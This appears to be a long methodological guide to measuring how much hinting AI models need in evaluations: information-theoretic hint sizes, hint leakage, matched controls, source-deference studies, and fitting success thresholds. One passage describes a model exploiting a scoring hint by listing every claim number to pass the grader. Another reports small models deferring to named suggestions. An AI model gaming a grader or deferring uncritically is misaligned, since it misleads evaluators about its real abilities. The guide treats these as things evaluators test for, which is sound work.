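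The example uses ResNet, a well-known design for image-recognition networks. The generator first outputs a question about which field the idea belongs to and assigns probabilities of 0.45 to language processing, 0.25 to robotics and 0.30 to computer vision. The guide picks computer vision, which counts as 1.74 bits. After two more questions, the generator produces the right idea, for a total of 7.38 bits.

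This total gives a lower bound on the generator's chance of reaching the same idea alone. Suppose it runs again without the guide and draws each answer at random from its own probabilities. The chance that it draws the guide's three answers is the product of their probabilities, 2⁻⁷·³⁸, or about 1 in 167. If the rest of its reasoning is the same, it then reaches the same idea. Other answers might lead there too, so its chance of reaching the idea is at least 1 in 167. Wen and colleagues prove the general result that if guidance uses K bits on average, the unguided generator succeeds with probability at least 2⁻ᴷ. When the judge accepts an idea only some of the time, they add the surprisal of acceptance to K.

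The bound holds for any guide. A poor guide chooses answers that take more bits, which weakens the bound but can't make it false, because the unguided run doesn't involve the guide. The bound is also conservative when the number of bits varies between runs. If a generator needs 10 bits in half its runs and 30 in the other half, the average of 20 implies that its chance of succeeding unguided is at least about 1 in a million, although the 10-bit runs alone guarantee about 1 in 2,000.

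Expert best-of-N lacks this guarantee because an ordinary agent doesn't choose its actions according to the prior 1/(i(i + 1)). Priced Guidance also adds no fixed number of bits for easy steps, except to account for retries. An answer with a probability of 0.99 adds only 0.014 bits. Because the guide may return to an earlier question and have the generator continue from there again, the method uses a prior that gives the first try a probability of 0.95. Each step therefore adds at least 0.074 bits, and a step that needs a second try adds 5.3.

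The researchers tested five models on 87 papers published between May and September 2026, after removing papers that a generator could recall from the title. The stricter of two judging standards required the paper's central method or object and the principle behind it. By this standard, the median hint size needed was 69.9 bits for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, 70.4 for its Opus 5, 71.6 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 102.4 for the open-weight GLM 5.3. The first three models differed more on the harder papers. To succeed on 80% of the papers, Fable 5.1 needed 104.3 bits, Astra 111.0 and Opus 5 141.3.

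One of the development papers presented SkillNet, a shared library of skills for AI agents. The guide's answers brought the generator to the right research area after 11.9 bits and to a reusable skill library after 32.8. At 48.2 bits, the proposal described a shared collection in which a language model checks contributions. The generator reached the idea of organizing skills by their relations to one another at 62.0 bits, and the judge accepted the proposal at 64.1. An ordinal scale would show these steps as four or five levels, but it would not show that the first two used about half the information.

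The study also shows why the length of a hint is a poor measure of its size. GLM 5.3 needed a median of 1,147 bits to reproduce a summary of a paper's idea word for word, more than ten times what it needed to reach the idea in its own words. Most of the information in a text specifies its wording rather than its idea, but scales that measure a hint by the fraction of a written solution it reveals count every word equally.

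The measured number of bits depends heavily on how the researchers ran the models. On 40 development papers, under the looser judging standard, letting Astra submit eight candidate ideas at a time instead of one lowered its median from 63.7 to 53.1 bits, which raises the guaranteed probability about 1,500-fold. GLM 5.3 needed 53.4 bits and GLM 5.2 needed 100.6, although they share a base model and differ only in later training. (Help through fine-tuning needs another measure, such as the number of trained parameters.) Raising Opus 5's reasoning effort to the maximum increased its median from 45.0 to 54.6 bits. A high number may therefore come from poor elicitation, and Wen and colleagues treat their figures as upper limits on the information needed.

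The median was 45.0 bits in one run of Opus 5 and 46.4 in another, but the bit counts for individual papers agreed only moderately between the runs. A reliable figure for a single task therefore needs several guided runs. Replacing the guide barely changed the median, so the result doesn't seem to depend much on which guide is used. The judge is a weaker point, because a language model may accept an idea phrased vaguely enough to fit many papers, and the researchers saw some vague phrasing.

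### Exchanging bits for attempts

If a model has a 2⁻ᵇ chance of producing the content of a hint, it should do so about once in 2ᵇ attempts. A 10-bit hint is therefore equivalent to about 1,000 attempts. With 1,024 independent attempts, the model has a 63% chance of producing the content at least once, and reaching a 95% chance takes about three times as many. This matters for safety evaluations because a user who lacks the expertise to give the hint may still be able to run the model that many times.

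Replacing a hint with more attempts requires a way to recognize success. A program can check whether a password works or whether code passes its tests, so a user can run 1,024 attempts and keep the one that succeeds. For research ideas, the judge in Priced Guidance compares each proposal with a summary of the real paper, which a user looking for a new idea doesn't have. Wen and colleagues say that their benchmark measures whether a model can produce the idea at least once in many attempts, and that knowing which ideas work is a separate ability. The task must also allow repeated attempts, since an agent that is locked out of an account after three wrong passwords can't make the other 1,021.

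The bit count also has to reflect how the model really behaves. Expert best-of-N counts 20 bits for 20 easy steps, which would imply about a million unaided attempts, even though the model succeeds on the first. The count can also be too low if a model repeats the same mistake in every attempt. For example, a model that gives an answer a 25% chance but never tries it won't succeed in one of every four attempts on average. The guarantee in Priced Guidance requires the unguided generator to draw its answers at random from the stated probabilities, so it doesn't cover a model that is simply asked for an idea.

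An evaluator can test this with a hint sweep. If a hint contains 2 bits and the model succeeds 80% of the time with it, the model should succeed at least 20% of the time without it, because it would come up with the hint's content in a quarter of its attempts. An unaided success rate of 2% would indicate that the model uses the idea much better when it appears in the prompt, or that the evaluator has underestimated the hint's size.

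Even when the exchange is valid, it quickly becomes impractical. At 30 bits it takes about a billion attempts, and at Fable 5.1's median of 69.9 bits about 10²¹. Combining models can help, because different models did well on different papers. An ensemble that picks Fable 5.1, Opus 5 or Astra at random for each attempt had a median of 55.8 bits, which improves the bound 18,000-fold over Fable 5.1 alone but still means more than 10¹⁶ attempts. Wen and colleagues caution against concluding that models are this far from producing good research ideas, because the figure concerns one particular idea and many others might be as good.

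Checking partial progress can greatly reduce the number of attempts. Suppose a 10-bit hint consists of five pieces of 2 bits each. A user who can check only the finished result needs about 1,024 attempts. A user who can check each piece and keep the correct ones needs about four attempts per piece, or 20 in total. To calculate the number of attempts, an evaluator therefore needs to know where a user could check and save the work, as well as the total number of bits.

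Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues estimate an agent's chance of finishing a task with k milestones within B attempts, where each attempt is one try at one milestone and has a small success rate p. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the chance is about Bpᵏ. If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, the chance is about (Bp)ᵏ/k!. With two milestones, a success rate of 1 in 1,000 and 100 attempts, the chance is about 1 in 10,000 if the agent restarts after each failure and 1 in 200 if it keeps its progress.

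They apply this to a task from Phuong and colleagues called "Implement paper", on which Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten runs at all four milestones. Phuong and colleagues put the upper limit on the success rate of one complete run below 1 in 2,700. In the reanalysis, an agent could make 185 attempts before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence, if every failure erases all progress, but only 10 if it keeps its progress. Both figures hold only if the prepared states were representative and the agent had no other route to the goal. Otherwise, the safe number of attempts could be lower.

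## Detecting hints that give the answer away

An evaluator can't tell from the number of bits in a hint whether the hint gives away the part of the task being tested. Suppose a model has to check a file of 200 expense claims and report the one that breaks the company's rules, or report that all of them are in order. If half the files contain a bad claim, telling the model that this file is one of them takes only 1 bit. But if the evaluator wants to know whether the model notices problems unprompted, that bit defeats the purpose of the test, because the model already knows there is a problem to find.

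*Leakage* occurs when a hint supplies part of the ability that the task tests. Whether a hint causes leakage depends partly on the test's purpose. For example, pointing a model to a program's vulnerable code ruins a test of finding flaws but not a test of exploiting them.

### Five kinds of leakage

In the table below, the bad claim is number 147, a hotel bill above the company's limit.

| Kind of leakage | Example of a hint | Check |
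|---|---|---|
| Stating the answer | "Claim 147 is over the hotel limit." | Search the hints for the answer, and compare the scores with a baseline that reveals the answer at a known rate |
| Narrowing the options | "It is claim 31, 147 or 182." | Give the model the hint without the file |
| Naming the place to look | "Check the hotel bills." | Try a matched control ("Check each type of expense") and a wrong hint ("Check the taxi receipts") |
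| Revealing that there is something to find | "One of these claims breaks the rules." | Give the same hint with a file in which every claim is in order |
| Revealing how success is scored | "An answer is correct if it includes the number of the bad claim." | Score the answers again under a rule that the hint doesn't describe |

A hint that lists three claims helps even a model that never opens the file, because the model can guess from the list. The hint "Check the hotel bills" only shortens the search, since the model still has to read the bills and know the limit. But it also implies that there is a bad claim. An evaluator can separate these two effects by making "One of these claims breaks the rules" its own, lower hint level.

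The hint about scoring could lead the model to list all 200 claim numbers, which the grader would mark correct. If the evaluator rescores the same answers and rejects any that name more than one claim, any gain from listing them all disappears. A matched control would describe the grading without revealing the loophole, for instance by saying that a program compares the answer with the correct claim number.

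### Searching for the answer and withholding the question

Searching for the answer is easy, but someone has to read the matches because some don't give the answer away. Van Adrichem and colleagues searched 600 solutions to competition problems that a model had rewritten to leave out the answer. The search found matches in 19 solutions, but only 4 of those stated the answer. A search also misses answers written in another form. In the number-base problem, the hint "Add the two bases, 21 and 49" doesn't contain the answer, 70, but the model only has to add the two numbers to get it.

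An evaluator can catch many of these cases by withholding the question. The model gets only the hint and the required answer format, and is asked for its best guess. A model that sees only "Add the two bases, 21 and 49" will answer 70, so it doesn't need the problem. With "It is claim 31, 147 or 182", a model that hasn't seen the file should be right about a third of the time, compared with about one time in 200 without the hint. The score on hints alone therefore estimates how often a model can succeed by guessing at that hint level.

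A hint can raise a model's score substantially just by making the answers easier to guess. Suppose a model knows the answer to 20% of a set of four-option questions and guesses on the rest. It scores 20% + 80%/4 = 40%. A hint that rules out two wrong options raises this to 20% + 80%/2 = 60%, although the model still knows only 20% of the answers. The wording of a question can also make its answer easier to guess. Van Adrichem and colleagues removed 14 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level academic problems, because they asked for a yes or no, listed the options in the text, or asked how many items in a list met some condition.

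This check can wrongly flag a harmless hint as a leak if the model recognizes a well-known problem from the hint and recalls its answer. It also doesn't work for hints that can't be separated from the question, such as the rewritten questions in STaD.

### A baseline that reveals the answer at a known rate

A sweep may contain thousands of hints, and an evaluator who finds that a few of them leak needs to know whether they matter. Van Adrichem and colleagues describe a useful baseline, which they call answer mixing. With probability H, the model gets credit for the reference answer, and otherwise it answers as usual. If its unaided accuracy is a, its accuracy at level H is

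H + (1 − H)a.

The success curve is a straight line from the unaided score to 100%. All models that score zero unaided have the same curve, because their accuracy at each hint level is H. Van Adrichem and colleagues prove more generally that when the hinted score depends only on the hint level and the unaided score, hints can't reveal any difference between models that the unaided scores don't already show.

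If two models both score zero unaided but score differently with the same hints, the hints probably don't just give away the answer. The Delphi models described earlier differed in this way under masking. Such a difference isn't conclusive, because a weak model may also be worse at copying an answer from its prompt.

The formula also works in reverse. If accuracy rises from a to b, the share of hints that would have to state the answer to explain the whole rise is (b − a)/(1 − a). For a rise from 20% to 60%, that share is half. If the evaluator reads a random sample of 100 hints and finds 4 that state the answer, such hints account for only about 3 of the 40 percentage points. Narrower hints and hints that name the place to look could account for some of the rest.

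### Matched controls

Adding any text to a prompt can change a model's answers, because it makes the prompt longer, moves the question, and may lead the model to read more carefully. A matched control is added text that resembles the hint in length and form but lacks its useful content. The difference between the model's scores with the hint and with the control estimates the effect of the useful content.

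Suppose a model finds the bad claim in 30% of files unaided and in 80% when told to check the hotel bills. If a matched control, which tells it to check each type of expense, raises the score to 75%, most of the gain came from searching more systematically. If the control leaves the score at 30%, the gain came from being told where to look. The evaluator then has to decide whether finding the right place was part of the ability under test, which a matched control can't determine. The placeholder test in STaD had the same limitation.

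A control can be hard to get right, and the largest test of matched controls for hints shows how much this matters. A hint taken from another problem has the right style and length but may mislead the model. A bland sentence is safer but may still distract it.

### The constraint-reasoning study

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, studied questions whose obvious answer ignores an unstated requirement. A widely shared example asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Many models answer "walk" because the distance is short, although the car has to be there. The researchers used 100 everyday scenarios of this type, each in four versions:

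- **Original:** the scenario only implies the constraint.
- **Explicit:** one added sentence states the constraint.
- **Filler:** a neutral sentence of similar length and form appears in the same position.
- **Removed:** the scenario keeps the misleading cue, but the constraint no longer applies. (In the car-wash example, the person might be going there only to buy a gift card.)

They ran 14 models, with eight or ten attempts at each version. One of the 14, Qwen3-32B, also graded all the answers. The table gives the accuracy of six models on a scale from 0 to 1.

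| Model | Original | Filler | Explicit | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4 | 0.792 | 0.632 | 0.926 | 0.505 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.886 | 0.833 | 0.923 | 0.604 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.928 | 0.853 | 0.956 | 0.715 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.907 | 0.889 | 0.910 | 0.779 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.762 | 0.694 | 0.944 | 0.765 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.686 | 0.627 | 0.857 | 0.872 |

To measure the effect of the hint's content, Li and colleagues subtract the filler score from the explicit score. This adjusted gain is largest for Llama-4, at 0.294, which they describe as strong evidence that the content matters. But the explicit sentence raised Llama-4's accuracy by only 0.134 over the original version. The other 0.160 comes from the filler lowering accuracy, which it did in all 14 models, by 0.018 to 0.160. On average, the adjusted gain was about 0.18, and the gain over the original version was about 0.10.

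The better figure depends on why the filler lowered the score. If any added sentence distracts the model, the explicit sentence did too, so the plain gain understates how much its content helped and the adjusted gain is the better estimate. But an irrelevant sentence may distract the model in a way that a relevant one doesn't, perhaps because the model reasons about why it is there. In that case, the adjusted gain overstates how much the hint helped, because it includes the filler's harm. The four versions can't distinguish these explanations, so an evaluator should report both gains. The plain gain is the one that matters to a user deciding whether to add the hint.

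A related problem is that the paper's table contradicts its account of Gemini 3 Pro. The explicit sentence raised the model's accuracy by only 0.003, and the filler lowered it. The model already scored 0.907 without help, so it had little room to improve. Yet Li and colleagues present the model, whose adjusted gain is just 0.021, as a case where added text explains a large apparent benefit from hints.

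### The hint ladder and its threshold

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues built a five-level ladder of hints, from the original scenario at level 0 to something close to the explicit statement at level 4. At each level above 0, they also ran three matched controls, whose labels refer to vocabulary, length and the misleading heuristic. They define the *minimum effective hint level* as the first level at which accuracy with the hint exceeds accuracy with the best control by more than 0.10, a margin they set in advance.

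All six models tested on the full ladder became more accurate with every level, while the controls stayed within 0.04 of the level-0 score. The models with a bias toward the constraint crossed the margin by level 2. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.4, which don't have this bias, crossed it by level 3. One caption has the weaker wording that "most" models crossed at these levels.

The flat controls are good evidence that the content of the hints caused the rise, but they are hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where filler lowered Llama-4's score by four times the largest change from any ladder control. The two experiments used different control texts, and the ladder covered fewer models, so the contrast may mean that some neutral sentences lower scores more than others. If so, it makes sense to use several controls and compare the hint with the highest-scoring one, so that a single harmful sentence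 can't inflate the result.

Applying the same margin with only one control could mislead an evaluator. Kimi K2.5 scored 0.103 higher with the explicit sentence than with the filler, which exceeds the margin, but only 0.028 higher than with no added text. An evaluator can avoid this by requiring the hint to beat both the filler and level zero by the margin.

A fixed margin also causes problems for models that already score near the top of the scale. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.886 on the original tasks and 0.923 with the constraint stated. Even if its best control score had fallen 0.04 below the original score, the gap would have been only 0.077. A model like this may never reach the minimum effective level, although it needs less help than most.

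The minimum effective hint level is the point where the content of the hints begins to make a clear difference, whatever the score. A model that rises from 0.30 to 0.45 while its controls stay flat has reached this level but still fails most of the tasks. The elicitation threshold, which is the smallest hint that lets the model meet a criterion of, say, 0.80, might be much higher.

### Tasks on which caution is a mistake

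A model can answer "drive" to the car-wash question because it has worked out that the car must be at the car wash, or because it usually picks the more cautious option. Both get the same score on the original question. A model that always chose the cautious answer would score 1 on the original tasks and 0 on those with the constraint removed, while a model that checked whether the constraint applied would do well on both.

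Seven of the 14 models scored at least 0.128 lower on the removed tasks than on the originals. Llama-4 dropped from 0.792 to 0.505. Li and colleagues also multiplied each scenario's accuracy on the two versions and averaged the products, which gave 0.342 for Llama-4. The average would be about 0.40 if success on one version were unrelated to success on the other. The lower figure means Llama-4 tended to fail the removed version of scenarios whose original version it got right, as a habit of cautious answers would predict. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B scored higher on the removed tasks and often ignored constraints that did apply. The other five models scored about the same on both.

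These comparisons describe the models' behavior without hints. They don't show how much of the explicit sentence's benefit came from encouraging caution, because the researchers didn't add it to the removed tasks, where it would have been false. They did test four general instructions on both versions with ten models: reason step by step, list the preconditions, break the goal into parts, and imagine that the most obvious resource is missing. Asking a model to list preconditions reveals that there may be something to find, without naming it.

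Asking for preconditions raised average accuracy on the original tasks by 0.043 and lowered it on the removed tasks by 0.423. The other three instructions had similar effects, and none of the 40 combinations of model and instruction raised accuracy on the original tasks without lowering it on the removed ones. The instructions made models mention the prerequisite in 84–96% of answers, up from 30–50%, whether or not it applied. An evaluator who ran only the original tasks would have missed the much larger loss on the removed ones.

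The size of that loss should be treated with some caution. Driving to a car wash to buy a gift card is unnecessary but still possible, so a cautious answer to a removed task may reflect preference more than failed reasoning. With extended reasoning turned on, Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 0.01 and 0.04 on the removed tasks at three of the four reasoning budgets. Its reported accuracy at the fourth was −0.02, which is impossible. Scores this low for a strong model could also reflect errors in the tasks or the grading. It would help to have people read a sample of the answers.

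The same design works for other hints that reveal there is something to find. The evaluator adds "One of these claims breaks the rules" to files with and without a bad claim. If the model reports a claim in nearly every file, its success on the files with a bad claim is weak evidence of good judgment. But the hint is false for half of the files, so a model that trusts it will be wrong on those files because of the hint, not because it misread them. A fairer wording for both versions is "Some of these files contain a claim that breaks the rules", which prompts the model to search without telling it whether this file contains a bad claim.

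### Whether the model already had the information

Li and colleagues also examined whether models represent the constraint internally before any hint states it. They used *linear probes*, simple classifiers that test whether a model's internal activations contain some piece of information. The probes had to distinguish original tasks from removed ones, using activations at the end of the prompt. They were right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B on scenarios left out of their training, where guessing would give 50%.

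This suggests that the explicit sentence works mainly as a reminder, but the probes alone can't establish that. Removing a constraint means rewriting part of the scenario, so a probe may detect typical signs of the rewriting. A model may also represent a fact without using it. The probe's output correlated only weakly with how strongly each model preferred the right answer to the tempting one, at 0.125 for Qwen3-14B and 0.224 for GPT-OSS-20B. Li and colleagues had set 0.30 as the minimum for saying that the information reaches the decision. They say both models stay below this at every layer, although their figure for GPT-OSS-20B's best layer is 0.302.

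They then tried to supply the missing connection by *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They copied activations at one layer and one position from the explicit version into the model's run on the original version. In Qwen3-14B, this multiplied the odds of the right answer against the tempting one by about 590, an increase of 6.38 in natural log-odds. On removed tasks, the same operation changed the log-odds by only 0.84.

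The small effect on removed tasks suggests that the copied activations did not simply contain the answer "drive". Such leakage inside the model would probably have disturbed the removed tasks about as much as the originals. The researchers' conclusion that the model has the information but fails to use it is therefore plausible for Qwen3-14B.

The case is weaker for GPT-OSS-20B. Patching had almost no effect on it, but stating the constraint in the prompt raised its accuracy from 0.765 to 0.941. A written hint can evidently help in ways that patching a single layer doesn't, so a failed patch doesn't show that the model lacked the information. The researchers didn't run probes on the other 12 models.

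### Deliberately wrong hints

A model may accept a hint without checking it, which an evaluator can measure by replacing some hints with wrong ones. Agrawal, Singla and colleagues (2024) did this in *Give Me a Hint*, testing 11 models on competition mathematics with helpful hints, misleading hints, and hints taken from a random other question. They report that the models were sensitive to misleading hints. The helpful hints came from a model that had seen both the question and the final answer. This arrangement is common, and it makes searching the hints for the answer especially important.

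Scores with right and wrong hints give a rough estimate of how often a model follows hints blindly. Suppose it does so with probability f and otherwise answers as it would unaided, with accuracy a. Its accuracy is then f + (1 − f)a with right hints and (1 − f)a with wrong ones. Say the model scores 30% unaided and 65% with right hints. If wrong hints lower its score to 15%, f is 50%, which predicts the observed 65% with right hints. If wrong hints lower it only to 28%, f is about 7%, which predicts only about 35% with right hints. The remaining 30 points would then come from the model making some use of the hint's content.

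The estimate assumes that the model follows right and wrong hints equally often, so the wrong hints have to be as plausible as the right ones. The estimate suits hints that state or imply an answer. A wrong hint about method is harder to interpret, since a model can reason carefully from a false premise and still reach a wrong answer.

### Following a hint because of its source

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly models follow a bare suggestion. It tested three small reasoning models, Qwen 3.5-2B, Gemma 4-E2B and SmolLM3-3B, on four-option questions from MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge. The researchers added a sentence such as "A professor thinks the answer is (C). What do you think?", or attributed the same suggestion to the user's friend or dog. They chose the suggested option regardless of whether it was correct. For each of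 800 questions per model, they sampled 200 or 500 answers with and without each hint.

All three models moved strongly toward the suggested answer. If Qwen would choose that answer to a question half the time without a hint, the average effect of the dog's opinion would raise this to about 92%, and the professor's to about 98%. For Gemma, the figures are about 89% and 97%. The friend's opinion had nearly the same effect as the dog's.

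In a separate test on 200 questions per model, Guo and colleagues told each model that the suggestion came from a predictor with a stated accuracy. They also told it that when the predictor is wrong, it picks at random among the three incorrect options. A predictor that is right 25% of the time therefore provides no information, and one that is never right rules out the option it names. The table gives the share of answers that matched the suggestion.

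| Stated accuracy of the predictor | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | 49.2% | 49.2% |
| 0% | 73.2% | 79.1% |
| 25% | 71.8% | 84.6% |
| 95% | 75.3% | 93.6% |
| 100% | 77.7% | 96.0% |

Both models chose the suggested option far more often even when the prompt said that the predictor is always wrong. Raising the stated accuracy from 0% to 100% added only 4.5 points for Gemma and 16.8 for Qwen. Most of the effect therefore came from naming an option at all. The models could use a negative suggestion when the prompt stated it plainly. If a model would otherwise choose option (C) half the time, adding "A professor thinks the answer is not (C)" would reduce that to about 4% for Qwen and about 18% for Gemma.

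The source's stated intent mattered more than its stated accuracy. When the suggestion came from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", the average effect would raise an option from 50% to only about 61%. Warnings not to trust a quoted web page also weakened the effect of a suggestion on that page, but didn't eliminate it.

One possible cause is training that rewards agreement with users. Guo and colleagues tested this in a very small model trained on artificial sequences. After they rewarded it equally for following an informative source and an uninformative one, it followed both, though it still followed the informative source more. This shows that such training can produce the pattern, but not that it did so in the three language models.

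These results mean that naming a hint's source can shift the threshold in a hint sweep. If level 1 says "you may want to consider" and level 2 says "an expert recommends", some of the difference in results may come from mentioning an expert. The evaluator should keep the stated source the same at every level, or leave it out. The results apply most directly to hints that state or narrow the answer, in models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. Guo and colleagues didn't test larger models because of the cost of so many samples, and larger models may weigh sources better.

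Models also follow suggestions more readily on some questions than on others, and the pattern is fairly consistent across sources. The effects of the dog's and the friend's suggestions on individual questions correlated at 0.78 to 0.89. From 425 questions where the suggested answer was wrong, Guo and colleagues selected the fifth on which Qwen had yielded most to the friend. When the malicious actor made the same wrong suggestion, Qwen's rate of choosing it rose by 19.1 points on those questions, compared with 5.9 points on a random selection. An evaluator can therefore use a few wrong hints to find the questions on which a model is most easily led, and treat its successes with hints there as weaker evidence.

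## Running the sweep and estimating the threshold

Once the hints are written and checked, the evaluator runs the model at each hint level and estimates the threshold from the results. A model can answer the same prompt correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next, so the estimate depends partly on how many attempts the evaluator runs and when they stop.

### Rules to fix in advance

Before the first run, the evaluator decides on the success criterion, the number of attempts at each level, the token budget (the maximum length of each answer, counted in words and pieces of words) and the rule for stopping. For example, the evaluator might make 20 attempts at every level, allow 16,000 tokens per attempt, and take the lowest level with at least 16 successes as the threshold.

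The closer a level's success rate is to the criterion, the more attempts it takes to tell them apart. Suppose the model succeeds 40% of the time at some level and the criterion is 50%. The level has a 24% chance of meeting the criterion with 20 attempts, but only about a 3% chance with 100. Van Adrichem and colleagues made 10 attempts per problem at each of 11 levels on competition mathematics and academic questions. For most Delphi sizes, they tested three copies trained from different random starting points. Each copy made 32 attempts per grade-school problem at every hinted level and 64 at level zero, where small models score lowest and chance matters most.

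Stopping early is safe only if it can't change the result. Under the 16-out-of-20 rule, the evaluator can abandon a level after five failures, because it can no longer pass. But an evaluator who stops as soon as the running success rate reaches the criterion will often stop on a lucky streak. If the true rate is 40% and the criterion is 50%, the running rate reaches 50% at some point in 80% of runs, and in half of those it does so on the first attempt.

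The evaluator should also check that the limits work. *Puzzling-Bench* requested a budget of 4,096 tokens, but the software connecting to the models couldn't enforce it, and 7% to 63% of answers ran longer, depending on the model. A separate limit of 600 seconds per call did take effect, and the models ran out of time mostly on puzzles they found hard. As a result, when the researchers reran some of the failed calls and included the results, accuracy fell from 55.0% to 50.6% for Grok 4.7 and from 65.0% to 62.9% for Kimi K3.

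Timeouts would probably affect the levels of a hint sweep unequally, since a model with less help tends to reason for longer. Leaving them out would raise the unaided score most and make the hints look less useful. Counting them as failures avoids this, but then a hint may raise the score only by saving time. Rerunning a sample of the failures with double the budget shows whether this is happening.

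Each attempt needs a new conversation with no trace of earlier attempts or smaller hints. For an agent, the evaluator also restores any files and accounts it may have changed. The evaluator runs the hint levels in random order because if all the unaided runs took place on Monday and all the hinted ones on Friday, a change in between, such as a model update, could look like an effect of the hints. The evaluator also runs some tasks twice without any hint to see how much scores change by chance.

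### Why the first success misleads

The simplest rule is to increase the hint until the model succeeds once. An and colleagues' k and the minimum effective hint in *Hint Tuning* both work this way. However, the result depends on the number of attempts. Suppose a model's true success rates on a task are 2%, 10%, 40% and 90% at levels 0 to 3. The table gives the chance of at least one success at each level, which is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ for a success rate p and n attempts.

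| Hint level | Success rate | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 18% | 64% |
| 1 | 10% | 65% | 99% |
| 2 | 40% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 3 | 90% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

With the same model and hints, the lowest level at which at least one success is more likely than not is level 3 for one attempt, level 1 for ten attempts, and level 0 for fifty. Each answer correctly describes what a user could get with that many tries. But two evaluators who each report "the first level with any success" can't compare their thresholds unless they made the same number of attempts.

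A single attempt per level is also unreliable. If the evaluator works upward and stops at the first success, the sweep ends at level 3 only 48% of the time. It ends at a lower level in 47% of cases, and in the other 5% the model never succeeds. Requiring 16 successes in 20 attempts puts the threshold at level 3 about 96% of the time.

This rule can produce a threshold even when the hints do nothing. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of success at each of five hint levels, the same as without a hint. With one attempt per level, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, and any success would lead the evaluator to report a threshold. With ten attempts per level, a false threshold is almost certain. The matched controls described earlier would expose the error, because the model would succeed just as often with them as with the hints.

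### Fitting a success curve

A threshold based on one level ignores the results at all the others. The alternative is to fit a curve to the whole sweep and read the threshold from the curve. A common choice is the logistic function, which is shaped like an S:

s(H) = g + (c − g) / (1 + e^(−k(H − m)))

Here s(H) is the probability of success at hint level H. The *guessing rate* g is the score the curve approaches when hints are too small to help, and the *ceiling* c is the score it approaches with the largest hints. The midpoint m is the level at which success is halfway between g and c, and k controls how steeply the curve rises. Solving for the level at which success reaches a criterion t gives

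H = m + (1/k) ln((t − g) / (c − t)).

Take a question with four options, so g is 25%, and suppose the fit gives a ceiling of 95%, a midpoint of 0.5 and a steepness of 10. The success rate at the midpoint is then 60%. A criterion of 80% gives a threshold of about 0.63. A criterion of 96% gives no threshold, because the curve never gets that high.

Evaluators sometimes report the midpoint itself as the threshold, which readers can easily mistake for the point where success becomes dependable. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses a logistic curve without a guessing rate to measure ability against task difficulty. It cautions that a model with an ability of 4 should be expected to succeed on only half the tasks of difficulty 4. Similarly, at the midpoint of a hint sweep, the model is about as likely to fail as to succeed.

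Van Adrichem and colleagues fit a curve to each model's average scores, estimating both the guessing rate and the ceiling. They also fit a joint law to hint level and model scale. In *Staying in the Sweet Spot*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) fix the ceiling at 100% and estimate the other three values. They take this form from item response theory, a branch of educational statistics that relates a person's chance of answering a question correctly to their ability. To use hint length in place of ability, they assume each additional piece of the solution makes the problem easier by the same amount.

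In a test of the logistic form, Qwen2.5-Math-7B made 100 attempts at each hint length. The logistic curve explained 93% of the variation in accuracy, with a typical error of 3 percentage points, compared with 69% and 16 points for a straight line. A fixed ceiling of 100% was reasonable for these problems because accuracy usually rose to nearly 100% once the critical steps were visible. It would be badly wrong for the small Delphi models, which scored at most 12% even with the whole solution in the prompt.

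Checking the fit of a curve with four unknown values requires at least five hint levels, preferably with several on the steep part. If the answer format determines the guessing rate g, the evaluator can fix it and estimate only the other three values. The formula treats equal steps in H as equal amounts of help, which is hard to justify for a ladder of written hints.

For ordinal levels, the evaluator can use an *isotonic fit*, which assumes only that success never falls as the hint grows. Where a higher level scores worse than the one below, the fit replaces both scores with their average. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model in *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* scored 87.8% with a 10% hint and 86.2% with a 20% hint, so an isotonic fit would put both at 87.0%. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) applies this method to single test questions, with a sequence of models in place of hint levels. It records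 the midpoint of the rise and the width of the interval containing the middle half of the rise. It also keeps the original scores, which is important for hint sweeps too, because the fit hides any level at which a hint lowered the score.

#### The uncertainty of the threshold

A threshold needs a confidence interval, as a score does. One way to calculate it is the *bootstrap*. The evaluator randomly draws a new set of results from the observed ones, with repeats allowed, then fits the curve again and records the threshold. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded thresholds form the interval. If the curve in some repetitions never reaches the criterion, the interval has no upper end, and the evaluator should report it that way.

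To estimate the uncertainty in a threshold on one task, the evaluator resamples the attempts. For a claim about a type of task, they should resample the tasks, because a different selection of tasks would have given a different result. *Puzzling-Bench* resamples its puzzles to get intervals for its ordinary scores, and GPT-6.1 Sol's score of 74.8% on 255 puzzles has an interval from 69.2% to 79.6%. With 40 tasks, the interval would be about two and a half times as wide.

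#### Tasks the model never solves

Some tasks stay unsolved at every hint level, and how an evaluator codes them can change the results. An and colleagues code them as −1. *Hint Tuning* codes them as N, the number of episodes in the full chain of reasoning, so they get the same value as problems the model solves only with the full chain. In its training data, 382 of 1,003 problems were labeled N.

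Suppose a model has thresholds of 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 on six tasks, and fails three others at every hint level up to the maximum of 4. The mean threshold is 0.67 if the unsolved tasks count as −1, 1.5 if the evaluator leaves them out, and 2.33 if they count as 4. The sweep shows only that the thresholds for the unsolved tasks, if they have any, are above 4. Statisticians call such values *censored*, and the same problem arises in medical trials that end while some patients are still alive.

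Reporting the share of tasks solved at or below each level also avoids this problem. In this example, the model solves one of the nine tasks at level 0, three by level 1, five by level 2 and six by level 3. The median threshold is 2 whatever number is assigned to the unsolved tasks, as long as they rank last. If the model had solved fewer than half the tasks, the median would also be "above 4".

### Adaptive searches

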